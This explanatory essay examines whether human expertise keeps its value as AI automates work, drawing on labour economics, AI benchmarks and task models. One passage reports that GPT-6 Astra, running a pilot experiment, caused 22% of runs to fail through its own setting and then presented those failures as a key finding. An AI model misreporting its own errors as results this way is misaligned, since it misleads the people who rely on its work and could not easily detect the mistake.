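# Is human expertise still needed as AI takes over routine creative and technical work?

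## What does it mean to say that human expertise is still needed?

Whether human expertise is still needed depends partly on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and partly on labour markets. Expertise here means the ability to do a specialised task that most workers cannot do without training, such as reading a scan or drafting a patent. Machines have displaced experts before, as when factories wiped out the handloom weavers' trade in the decades after 1815. AI differs mainly in its range, since the same few systems now write software, answer medical questions and draw pictures.

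As of December 2026, the strongest of these systems are large language models, which are trained on enormous collections of text, code and images. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which plan and carry out the steps needed to reach a goal the user sets. Agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has proved major theorems that had long been open. It also produces text and pictures that readers often cannot tell from human work. It still makes mistakes, and the methods for getting it to follow instructions are imperfect.

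### Expertise, tasks and jobs

Expertise commands extra pay only when it serves a goal that people will pay for and few people have it. Autor and Thompson's lecture slides, *Expertise* (2026), compare a crossing guard, with median US earnings of $36,370 a year, to an air traffic controller, with $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but as the economist David Autor explained in Noema's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, most controllers could fill in for a crossing guard tomorrow, while a guard would need years of training to fill in for a controller. Expertise can lose its premium when demand falls, as happened to farriers when fewer people needed horses shod. It can also lose its premium when it stops being scarce, as happened with spelling, which everyone still wants done correctly but software now makes abundant.

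A task is one unit of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person does. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that a radiologist reads X-rays but also talks with patients, confers with other doctors and manages staff. The same task can be the skilled part of one job and a chore in another. Proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but a distraction for a professor, so a machine that proofreads well threatens the assistant but gives the professor more time for other work.

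The tasks bundled into a job are also hard to separate. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the paper behind the slides, gives the example of travel receipts. Only the traveller knows what each expense was for, so there is no profession of receipt managers. A machine that does most of the tasks in a job may therefore still leave a person to do the rest.

### Substitutes, complements and exposure

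AI substitutes for a skill when it lowers demand for that skill, and complements a skill when it makes the skill more valuable. Automatic exchanges substituted for telephone switchboard operators. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) gives an example of technology complementing a skill, drawn from its writer's own work as an editor. Looking up cited articles online takes much less time than walking to the library stacks, so the editor now checks many more of them.

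Automation and augmentation describe who does a task. In automation, AI does it in place of a person, while in augmentation a person does it with AI's help. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of an automating request and "let's write this report together" as an augmenting one. By this classification, augmentation made up 52% of work on the website of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, down from 57% a year earlier.

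A tool can keep a person at work without keeping that person's training valuable. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with federal certification and median US pay of $79,000. The "Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified worker through each repair. The "Assistant" studies a trained technician's photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork. A person repairs the plane with either tool, but only the Assistant leaves a reason to pay for a mechanic's training.

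AI exposure, the measure behind many headlines about jobs at risk, does not capture this difference. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard version in *GPTs are GPTs*. They had human annotators and GPT-4 judge, for each task in a US government database of occupations, whether access to a language model would at least halve the time needed at equal quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that about 19% could have at least half affected. They also stated that the measure does not distinguish between augmenting labour and displacing it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tabulates a version of these scores for 923 occupations, with dishwashers at 0 and mathematicians at 1. The mathematicians' score means that AI could at least halve the time for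 every task on their list, but it does not show whether employers will hire fewer mathematicians or more.

The scores are also less reliable than their precision suggests. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, and that added software would raise the share to between 47 and 56%, so most of the exposure depended on tools that had yet to be built. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) re-rated 18,796 pairs of occupation and task with seven newer models, and traced the largest gap from the 2023 scores to how much credit to give for software integrations that do not exist yet. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a replication in which three later models applied the original rubric and average exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6. Exposure scores are a reasonable guide to where to look for change, but they do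 not predict well what the change will be.

### Why "routine" no longer marks what machines can do

For about two decades, economists had a good rule of thumb for which tasks a computer could take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 did when it wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Record-keeping and calculation were routine in this sense. Legal writing, medical diagnosis, and persuading and managing people were not, and the economists expected computers to make workers who did those things more valuable.

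The reasoning rested on the philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A person can ride a bicycle or recognise a friend in a baby photograph without being able to state the rules for doing so, and a programmer cannot write a program for a task without stating its rules. The theory could also explain about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. The paper that proposed it hedged about the future, saying that tasks demanding creativity and complex communication "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers.

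Current models avoid the obstacle by learning from examples. A model learns the patterns of a good legal brief from a great many briefs, without anyone writing down the rules. Autor and Thompson illustrate the change with medical diagnosis. An older system built around ten variables could only estimate the weight of each more precisely, while a system that learns from raw data can discover that an eleventh variable also predicts the disease.

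The exposure figures have faults, but they fit this account. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rose with the writing and programming skills a job required, and that it correlated negatively with older measures of routine manual work. Dishwashing, for example, is very repetitive but ranks at the bottom of the exposure scale.

Economists have not settled on a new dividing line between human and machine work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose measurability. They argue that machines can learn any task, however prestigious it used to be, once success at it can be reduced to a metric. This fits much recent experience but remains a theoretical proposal, and they expect the line to keep moving as AI turns more unmeasured things into data. Acemoglu and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that because AI does not follow fixed rules, it is less trustworthy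 than a conventional program when acting alone but more useful as a collaborator. How far that holds depends on AI's error rates, which have been falling.

Because a trained model learns from examples, people mostly cannot inspect it to see how it reached an answer, the way an engineer can read a conventional program line by line. They have to judge the output instead.

### Validator, critic and creator

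Suppose a magazine commissions an article on why rents have risen in one city, with an illustration and a chart of ten years of rent data. A person might keep any of three roles. The creator originates the work, the validator checks whether it is correct, and the critic judges whether it is good or worth having.

| | Creator | Validator | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article | Finds the story, interviews tenants, writes the draft | Confirms names, quotations and figures | Decides whether the piece has a point and deserves the space |
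| Illustration | Conceives and draws the image | Checks that it shows the right building and copies nobody's work | Picks the one version in twenty that suits the piece |
| Chart | Chooses the comparison and plots it | Compares the plotted values with the source data | Asks whether the chart adds anything to the text |

These roles are separate, since a chart can be accurate but pointless, and a striking illustration can show the wrong street. The importance of each role also varies across the package. Anyone with the rent data can check whether the chart is right, but very little about the illustration is right or wrong, and most of the human work there is choosing. The editor's original brief counts as creation in this scheme because the idea starts there, even if a machine then writes every sentence.

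Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe the critic's skill more fully. They call it discernment, the ability to tell good work from passable work, and what fits an occasion from what merely follows procedure. They also hold that the validator must answer for the result when it is wrong, a duty that a fact-checking program could not easily take on. Their argument is philosophical and built around the case of one accountant, and it does not settle how many people such duties would employ.

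Usage records give some idea of how much room people leave for these roles. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article ran to 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's tool for running agents, had one human prompt. A person has many chances to act as critic over 13 rounds, but after a single prompt can only check or judge the finished draft. We can't tell from the number of prompts whether anyone did.

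### Four reasons to keep a person

The simplest reason to keep a person is that AI cannot do the task. For example, a language model cannot sit in a tenant's kitchen and notice the damp behind the cupboard. Evidence for such claims comes from testing machines against people on the same task. It goes out of date quickly, because any claim about what AI cannot do applies only to particular models at a particular date. The 2003 list of tasks that computers would help with but not take over included legal writing and medical diagnosis.

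Often AI can do the task, but someone must check the result. A model can draft the rent article in minutes and include a made-up quotation. The need for a human checker depends on how often the AI errs, how much harm an error does, and whether the checker actually finds it. How long this need will last is disputed. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while the cost of verifying the output stays tied to human time, so checking becomes scarcer as AI improves. The history of chess suggests that the need could end sooner. Autor and Thompson recount that teams of a human and a program briefly beat either alone, until stronger programs made the human partner useless. But chess games, unlike magazine articles, end in an undisputed result, so the comparison is weakest for work that is most expensive to check.

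A law or a customer can require a person's involvement however well the machine performs. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, in force from 2 August 2026, requires publishers to disclose when AI has generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. An article on rents would very probably qualify. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July cover an exception for text under human review or editorial control for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A quick read is not enough, according to Reed Smith's law firm guide *Always read the label*, because a person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance. Another law firm guide, Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, warns that the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. The magazine may still publish without a human editor if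 it prints the label. Evidence for this kind of need comes from statutes, contracts and what customers will pay extra for. The need ends if legislators or buyers change their minds, which may happen soon or not at all.

Lastly, a person may be cheaper than AI. Anthropic found that more valuable AI outputs tend to use more computing, which costs money. A picture editor who knows the magazine's style may crop an illustration in less time than it takes to explain the job to an agent. The evidence here is a comparison of prices, and the long trend favours AI. By 2003 the real price of computing power had already fallen more than a trillion-fold. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) considers the limiting case, in which machines can do every task at some computing cost. People would still have plenty of work, but their labour would be worth only the cost of the computing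 it saved.

### Needed, employed and well paid

That limiting case shows that two common claims can differ greatly: that some human input is needed, and that many experts will have well-paid work. If the magazine replaces ten writers with one editor who checks ten machine drafts, it still needs human input, but nine people have lost their jobs. If checking becomes so simple that anyone can do it, the magazine still needs a checker, but the pay will be closer to the crossing guard's than the controller's.

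Computers changed the work of two groups of American clerks, but employment and pay moved in opposite directions for each group. Autor and Thompson estimate that between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Employers needed people in both occupations throughout. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to whether machines took over the expert or the inexpert part of each job.

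Tests of what AI can do therefore cannot settle the claim about jobs and pay. Settling it requires payroll records and some idea of how demand responds to lower costs. For example, a magazine that can produce an article for a tenth of the old cost may commission many more articles, and then need more editors than before.

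## Which professional tasks can AI already do as well as people?

Researchers can test whether AI matches professionals by giving it work that people were paid to do and comparing the results. As of late 2026, the leading model produces acceptable work for about two in five of the freelance projects in one such test, up from one in forty a year earlier. AI does best on clearly specified tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, and worst on tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a useful experiment.

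### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, which tests AI models on professional tasks. The paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew from their own work. The tasks span 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). The model receives the instructions and files for one task, and experts compare its output with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of these comparisons and OpenAI's GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, the news site CoinGeek reported.

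A month later, the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a test built from whole freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test has 240 projects from the hiring platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and paid $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Manus, the best agent at launch, passed on 2.5% of projects.

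| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals drew from their own work | Finished projects by Upwork freelancers |
| What the AI receives | Instructions and files for one task | A brief and input files for a whole project |
| How people judge it | Experts compare two outputs blind | Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it |
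| Best first score | 47% won or tied (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% accepted (Manus) |
| Newest scores of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra about 45 rating points below GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version (September) | Claude Fable 5.2 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% (November) |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, nearly double that of the next model. Part of the rise up to July was due to a better set-up. The testers raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, which was not far below the median freelancer fee for a project. They also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The November scores in the table come from Anthropic's published comparisons,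 as cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

GDPval's newest results are harder to compare with its first ones because they show how models rank against each other, but not how often they match a professional. They come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, which runs an adapted version and reports Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 45 points above its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which means it would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. The newer model may have rated lower because it took fewer turns per task, 24 compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

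### Why the first scores were so far apart

Both tests measured whether the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's, so a stricter standard probably does not explain the difference between 47% and 2.5%, but the tasks were different. GDPval tasks are well specified and largely self-contained. One Remote Labor Index project was to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone and deliver a 3D model and photorealistic renders in two colours of gold. Another was to turn a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements into a floor plan, furniture layouts and renders of a new bathroom. All the files in a project have to be consistent with each other, and nobody is available to answer questions during the work.

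A project with many parts can fail because of one of them. Suppose a project has five parts and the AI gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole project right only 3% of the time. If it gets each part right 80% of the time, that figure rises to 33%. Real projects are not this simple, but the example shows how steady improvement on the parts can look like a sudden leap in the pass rate for whole projects.

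Some evidence suggests that AI's underlying abilities improved steadily. Scale Labs found that newer models consistently beat older ones in direct comparisons, even though nearly all of them failed nearly every project. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous gains and little sign of abrupt jumps confined to a few kinds of task.

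Many of the freelance projects also require an agent to operate design or video software through its windows and menus. In July, the Center for AI Safety described this as one of the skills agents were weakest at. Agents are improving at this too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap between the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole projects, and GDPval, which tests single tasks, has narrowed a great deal. The best score on the Remote Labor Index is now close to GDPval's initial score. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval performance was also improving roughly linearly from model to model, so whole projects are probably still harder for AI than single tasks.

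### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that AI can complete. Length here means the time a human expert needs, since the AI is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks against the clock, and each model then attempts every task six times. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR then fits a curve, which can be written as:

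p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of roughly that length. It always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

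The horizon has grown fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update in November with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

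The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

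A long horizon on METR's tasks also does not imply an equally long one on ordinary work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or outside contractor, since someone who already knows a project would often be faster. METR also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

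On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. The time a task takes a person seems to be a good guide to its difficulty for AI within programming, but a poor one across different kinds of work.

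### What AI does well and badly

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even when given many examples of Epoch's style, while a staff designer made a simple one.

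METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

| Kind of work | How well AI does it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
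| Short, well-specified programming tasks | Reliably | They fall far below the week-long horizon on METR's tasks |
| Simple charts | Reliably | Fable 5.1 usually succeeds first time, so Epoch dropped the task from its test |
| Sound effects, separating vocals, logos, written reports, data retrieval | Fairly reliably | Even the weaker agents of 2025 had most of their freelance successes here |
| Programming tasks that take an expert a week | Unevenly | GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time |
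| Reasoning over professional documents | Unevenly | GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts in a test that Artificial Analysis reports |
| Animation, floor plans, 3D models | Unevenly | Clear gains by July 2026, but Fable 5's published examples were not acceptable as finished work |
| Transcribing music, playtesting real-time games | Badly | Out of reach for the models tested by July 2026 |
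| Designing experiments and tests | Badly | METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful |

The best model overall may not be the best at a particular kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in specialist fields such as chip design and law, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) rates it as bad at software engineering.

One explanation for the overall pattern is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score the attempts. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

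Most of the failures that graders recorded on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 were obvious. Scale Labs reports that 45.6% of failed projects contained poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% contained incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files appeared in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a project could fail in more than one way.

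Some newer failures take more expertise to notice. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive render made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a client would discover only by opening it. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as a judge, the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. The agent still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress, but it could not measure how much of the work was good enough to sell.

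### Do the tests already contain the expert's work?

In all these tests, people chose the problem, gathered the files and decided what would count as success. In the magazine example, the equivalent would be asking AI to plot ten years of rents after an editor has noticed the story and found the data. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, even high scores would not mean that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

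Both tests are set up in ways that make the work easier for AI. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they received more context, so whoever supplies that context is doing part of the work. For the Remote Labor Index, the researchers started with 550 projects and kept 240 after checking them for completeness, reproducibility and quality. They also excluded work that required talking with the client, so an agent never has to work out what a confused client wants, which can be a large part of a designer's job.

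But human freelancers also worked from a brief, and a client who wants a ring redesigned doesn't need to know anything about 3D modelling. When AI matches the freelancer on such a project, it has done the specialised part of the work. The objection is therefore more reassuring for people who decide what work to do than for people who mainly follow instructions.

Another reply is that models increasingly set up problems themselves. Early users of GPT-6 Astra at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describe it making benchmarks, estimating costs, handling budgets and collecting human ratings. They put the cost at about $100 over two days, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. These are reports from enthusiastic users rather than results from a controlled test, but the work they describe goes well beyond filling in a template.

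GPT-6 Astra did less well on similar work in Epoch's test. When it ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading only the finished write-up could easily have missed the mistake. Hong and colleagues also found that AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

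So far the evidence suggests that models can do much of the work of setting up a problem, but that people still need to decide whether the problem is worth solving and whether the set-up makes sense. AI's successes in mathematics do little to change this, since many of them answered questions that people had already posed. The same is true of the two open problems in black hole physics that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among its new model's results. Newer models do not yet meet the standard at Epoch either. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on the group's tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none performed well enough to meet Epoch's standard for employees.

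## When does automating part of a job make the remaining expertise more valuable?

AI can now do many of the tasks in a professional's job, but it rarely does the whole job to a professional's standard. The expertise of whoever does the remaining tasks tends to become more valuable when AI takes over the easier tasks and less valuable when it takes over the harder ones. The outcome can also change if good AI work on some tasks makes a person's work on the others more valuable, or if employers redesign the job.

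The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy, and cheaper, better legal services might attract more clients. Or there might be less legal work left for people to do, and fewer lawyers.

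### The hardest task left sets the entry requirement

Autor and Thompson's model in *Expertise* makes two assumptions. The first is that anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. The second is that workers cannot divide a job's tasks among themselves, so each worker must be able to do every task that a machine does not. Someone who cannot do the hardest remaining task produces nothing in that job.

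Suppose a job has tasks of difficulty 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and workers' skill is spread evenly along the same scale. Only the top fifth of workers can do the job. If a machine takes over the task at 8, the top half can do it, and the newcomers push pay down. If it takes over the tasks at 2 and 5 instead, the top fifth can spend all their time on the work that few others can do, so they produce more and earn more.

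Autor and Thompson also argue that removing easy tasks shrinks the pool of qualified workers. The ladder alone does not imply this, because the hardest task is the same as before. The pool could shrink if people who got by mainly on the easy tasks are not good enough to do the hardest task all day, or if the occupation takes on new expert tasks at the same time.

The two groups of American clerks described earlier show both patterns. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but those tasks were the easier part of an accounting clerk's job and the harder part of an inventory clerk's.

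| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical tasks open to computers | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Checking stock against specifications, computing prices |
| Typical tasks left for people | Solving problems and making decisions that need specialised knowledge | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Number of workers, 1980 to 2018 | Fell by about a third | Nearly tripled |
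| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 to 2018 | Rose by about 39% | Fell by about 13% |

Two occupations are weak evidence, so Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations covering US civilian employment. They measured the expertise a task requires by scoring the words in its description. A word scores highly if it is rare in ordinary English and its subject area is easy to predict. For example, "catheter" is rare and appears mostly in medical writing, while "carry" is common across subjects. The scores predicted which occupations paid more. They probably miss some kinds of skill, such as calming a frightened patient, which is hard to do but easy to describe in common words.

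Autor and Thompson then worked out which tasks each occupation had lost and gained between 1977 and 2018. The US government's job descriptions from those two years often use different words for the same task, so Autor and Thompson converted each task's description into a point in a mathematical space where descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added.

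Relative pay rose in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, and fell in those that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction to pay. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank but their pay did not fall.

A task can disappear from a job description for reasons other than automation, so Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had vanished. This hypothetical change predicted the real changes in expertise and pay over the next four decades. It also helps explain why routine occupations lost jobs without consistently losing pay.

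The evidence on pay is stronger than the explanation for employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could have fallen because each clerk did more and customers wanted only so much bookkeeping. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that customers respond strongly to lower prices. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to train, because employers will compete for a new clerk if qualified clerks are scarce, but not if customers don't want more bookkeeping.

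It is not yet clear whether AI will mostly remove easy tasks or hard ones. The Scaffold's *the work that remains*, a newsletter from a company that sells workplace assessments, reports that in figures Anthropic published in January 2026, the tasks AI covers tend to require more education than the other tasks in the same occupation. Technical writers, for instance, would lose the task of analysing developments to decide what needs revising (associated with 18.7 years of education on average) and keep the task of drawing sketches (13.6 years). If AI removes the harder tasks, Autor and Thompson's model implies lower pay and easier entry. But the job may still require expertise in those tasks, because someone who uses AI for a task may need to know how to do it in order to judge the result.

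Ranking expertise on a single ladder is also a simplification. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers as having different mixes of skills, and finds that changes in the content of jobs have large and uneven effects on earnings. When AI takes over the writing in a reporter's job, a reporter who interviews well but writes badly could gain, while a colleague who writes well but interviews badly could lose.

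### When the remaining work counts for more

In Autor and Thompson's model, workers either can or cannot do a task. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers how well they do it. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal, in which one bad component can ruin the whole product. Autor applied the theory to automation in 2015, arguing that when some steps become more reliable or cheaper, the remaining human steps become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

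Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics of Gans and Goldfarb's version. A job has n tasks, and the value of the output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker has h hours to divide among the tasks, and the quality of each is a times the hours spent on it. The firm can also rent a machine that does any one task at a fixed quality θ. If machines do k of the tasks and the worker divides the day evenly among the rest, output is:

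Y = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Each machine therefore sets the quality of its own task and gives the worker more time to do the other tasks well. Gans and Goldfarb call the effect of this extra time on quality the focus mechanism.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores what the worker and the machine cost. A worker has eight hours for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the three qualities multiplied together. Without a machine, the worker spends 2.67 hours on each task, and output is about 19. If a machine does one task at quality θ, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output is 4 × 4 × θ, or 16θ. That exceeds 19 once θ passes about 1.19, so the machine can be worth using even when it does the task less than half as well as the worker did.

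With two tasks automated, the worker spends all eight hours on the last one and output is 8θ², which exceeds 16θ once θ passes 2. With all three automated, output is θ³, which exceeds 8θ² only once θ passes 8. The worker keeps the last task until then because a full day's attention makes the worker very good at it.

| Machine quality | Best arrangement | Output | Output with machines alone | What the worker adds |
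| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Worker does all three tasks | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| 1.5 | Machine does one task | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | Machines do two tasks | 72 | 27 | 45 |
| 5 | Machines do two tasks | 200 | 125 | 75 |
| 7.5 | Machines do two tasks | 450 | 422 | 28 |
| 9 | Machines do all three tasks | 729 | 729 | 0 |

The last column shows the most an employer would pay for the worker if machines cost nothing. This amount quadruples as machine quality rises from 1 to 5, then falls to zero while output keeps growing. If labour costs money, the worker loses the job slightly before machine quality reaches 8. At a wage of 15, for example, the employer would switch to machines alone at about 7.75.

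Gans similarly argues that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may contribute more even as the employer's alternative gets better. The Marginal Revolution blog post *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took the paper as further evidence that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. This goes further than the paper's abstract, where the claim is only that labour income can rise under partial automation.

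Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt machines in batches. Suppose each machine in the example costs 50, in the same units as output. A firm would use no machines until their quality reached about 3.86, and would then automate two tasks at once, because one machine would not pay for itself. An occupation could therefore show no change for years while the machines were getting much better.

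Much depends on whether extra time improves the work. A radiologist may read a difficult scan better with another ten minutes, but a proofreader who has already found every error cannot do better by looking again. In the example, if extra time made no difference, the first machine would have to match the worker's 2.67 before it was worth using.

It also matters whether task qualities multiply. The Scaffold describes an Anthropic estimate as large-scale empirical confirmation that they do, but the estimate can't confirm this because Anthropic assumed that tasks are complements. Under that assumption, its estimate of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points to between 0.7 and 0.9.

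Even when each worker becomes more valuable, an employer may need fewer workers if demand does not keep up. Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. If a $10 million system automates the only task left in a job, the firm saves the whole wage, but if it automates one task out of twenty, the firm still has to pay a worker. By this reasoning, long-haul truck drivers may be more likely to lose their jobs to automation than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores.

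One commenter on Imas's article suggested that firms might wait until outside technology can do nearly everything in a complicated white-collar job, then invest in automating the rest and replace the workers very quickly. Rising pay would then be a poor sign of long-term job security.

### Which jobs can an employer split?

Autor and Thompson assume that employers cannot break up a job, so in their analysis the clerks kept every task that computers did not take. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) ask how much breaking up a job would cost. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task alone, leaving the worker only the other.

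A job is called a weak bundle when its tasks can be split at little cost. Once AI can do one task alone, the job narrows to the other, and demand for workers falls if customers do not buy much more at the lower price. In a strong bundle, splitting the tasks costs too much, so the worker keeps both, does one of them better with AI, and keeps a share of the resulting revenue.

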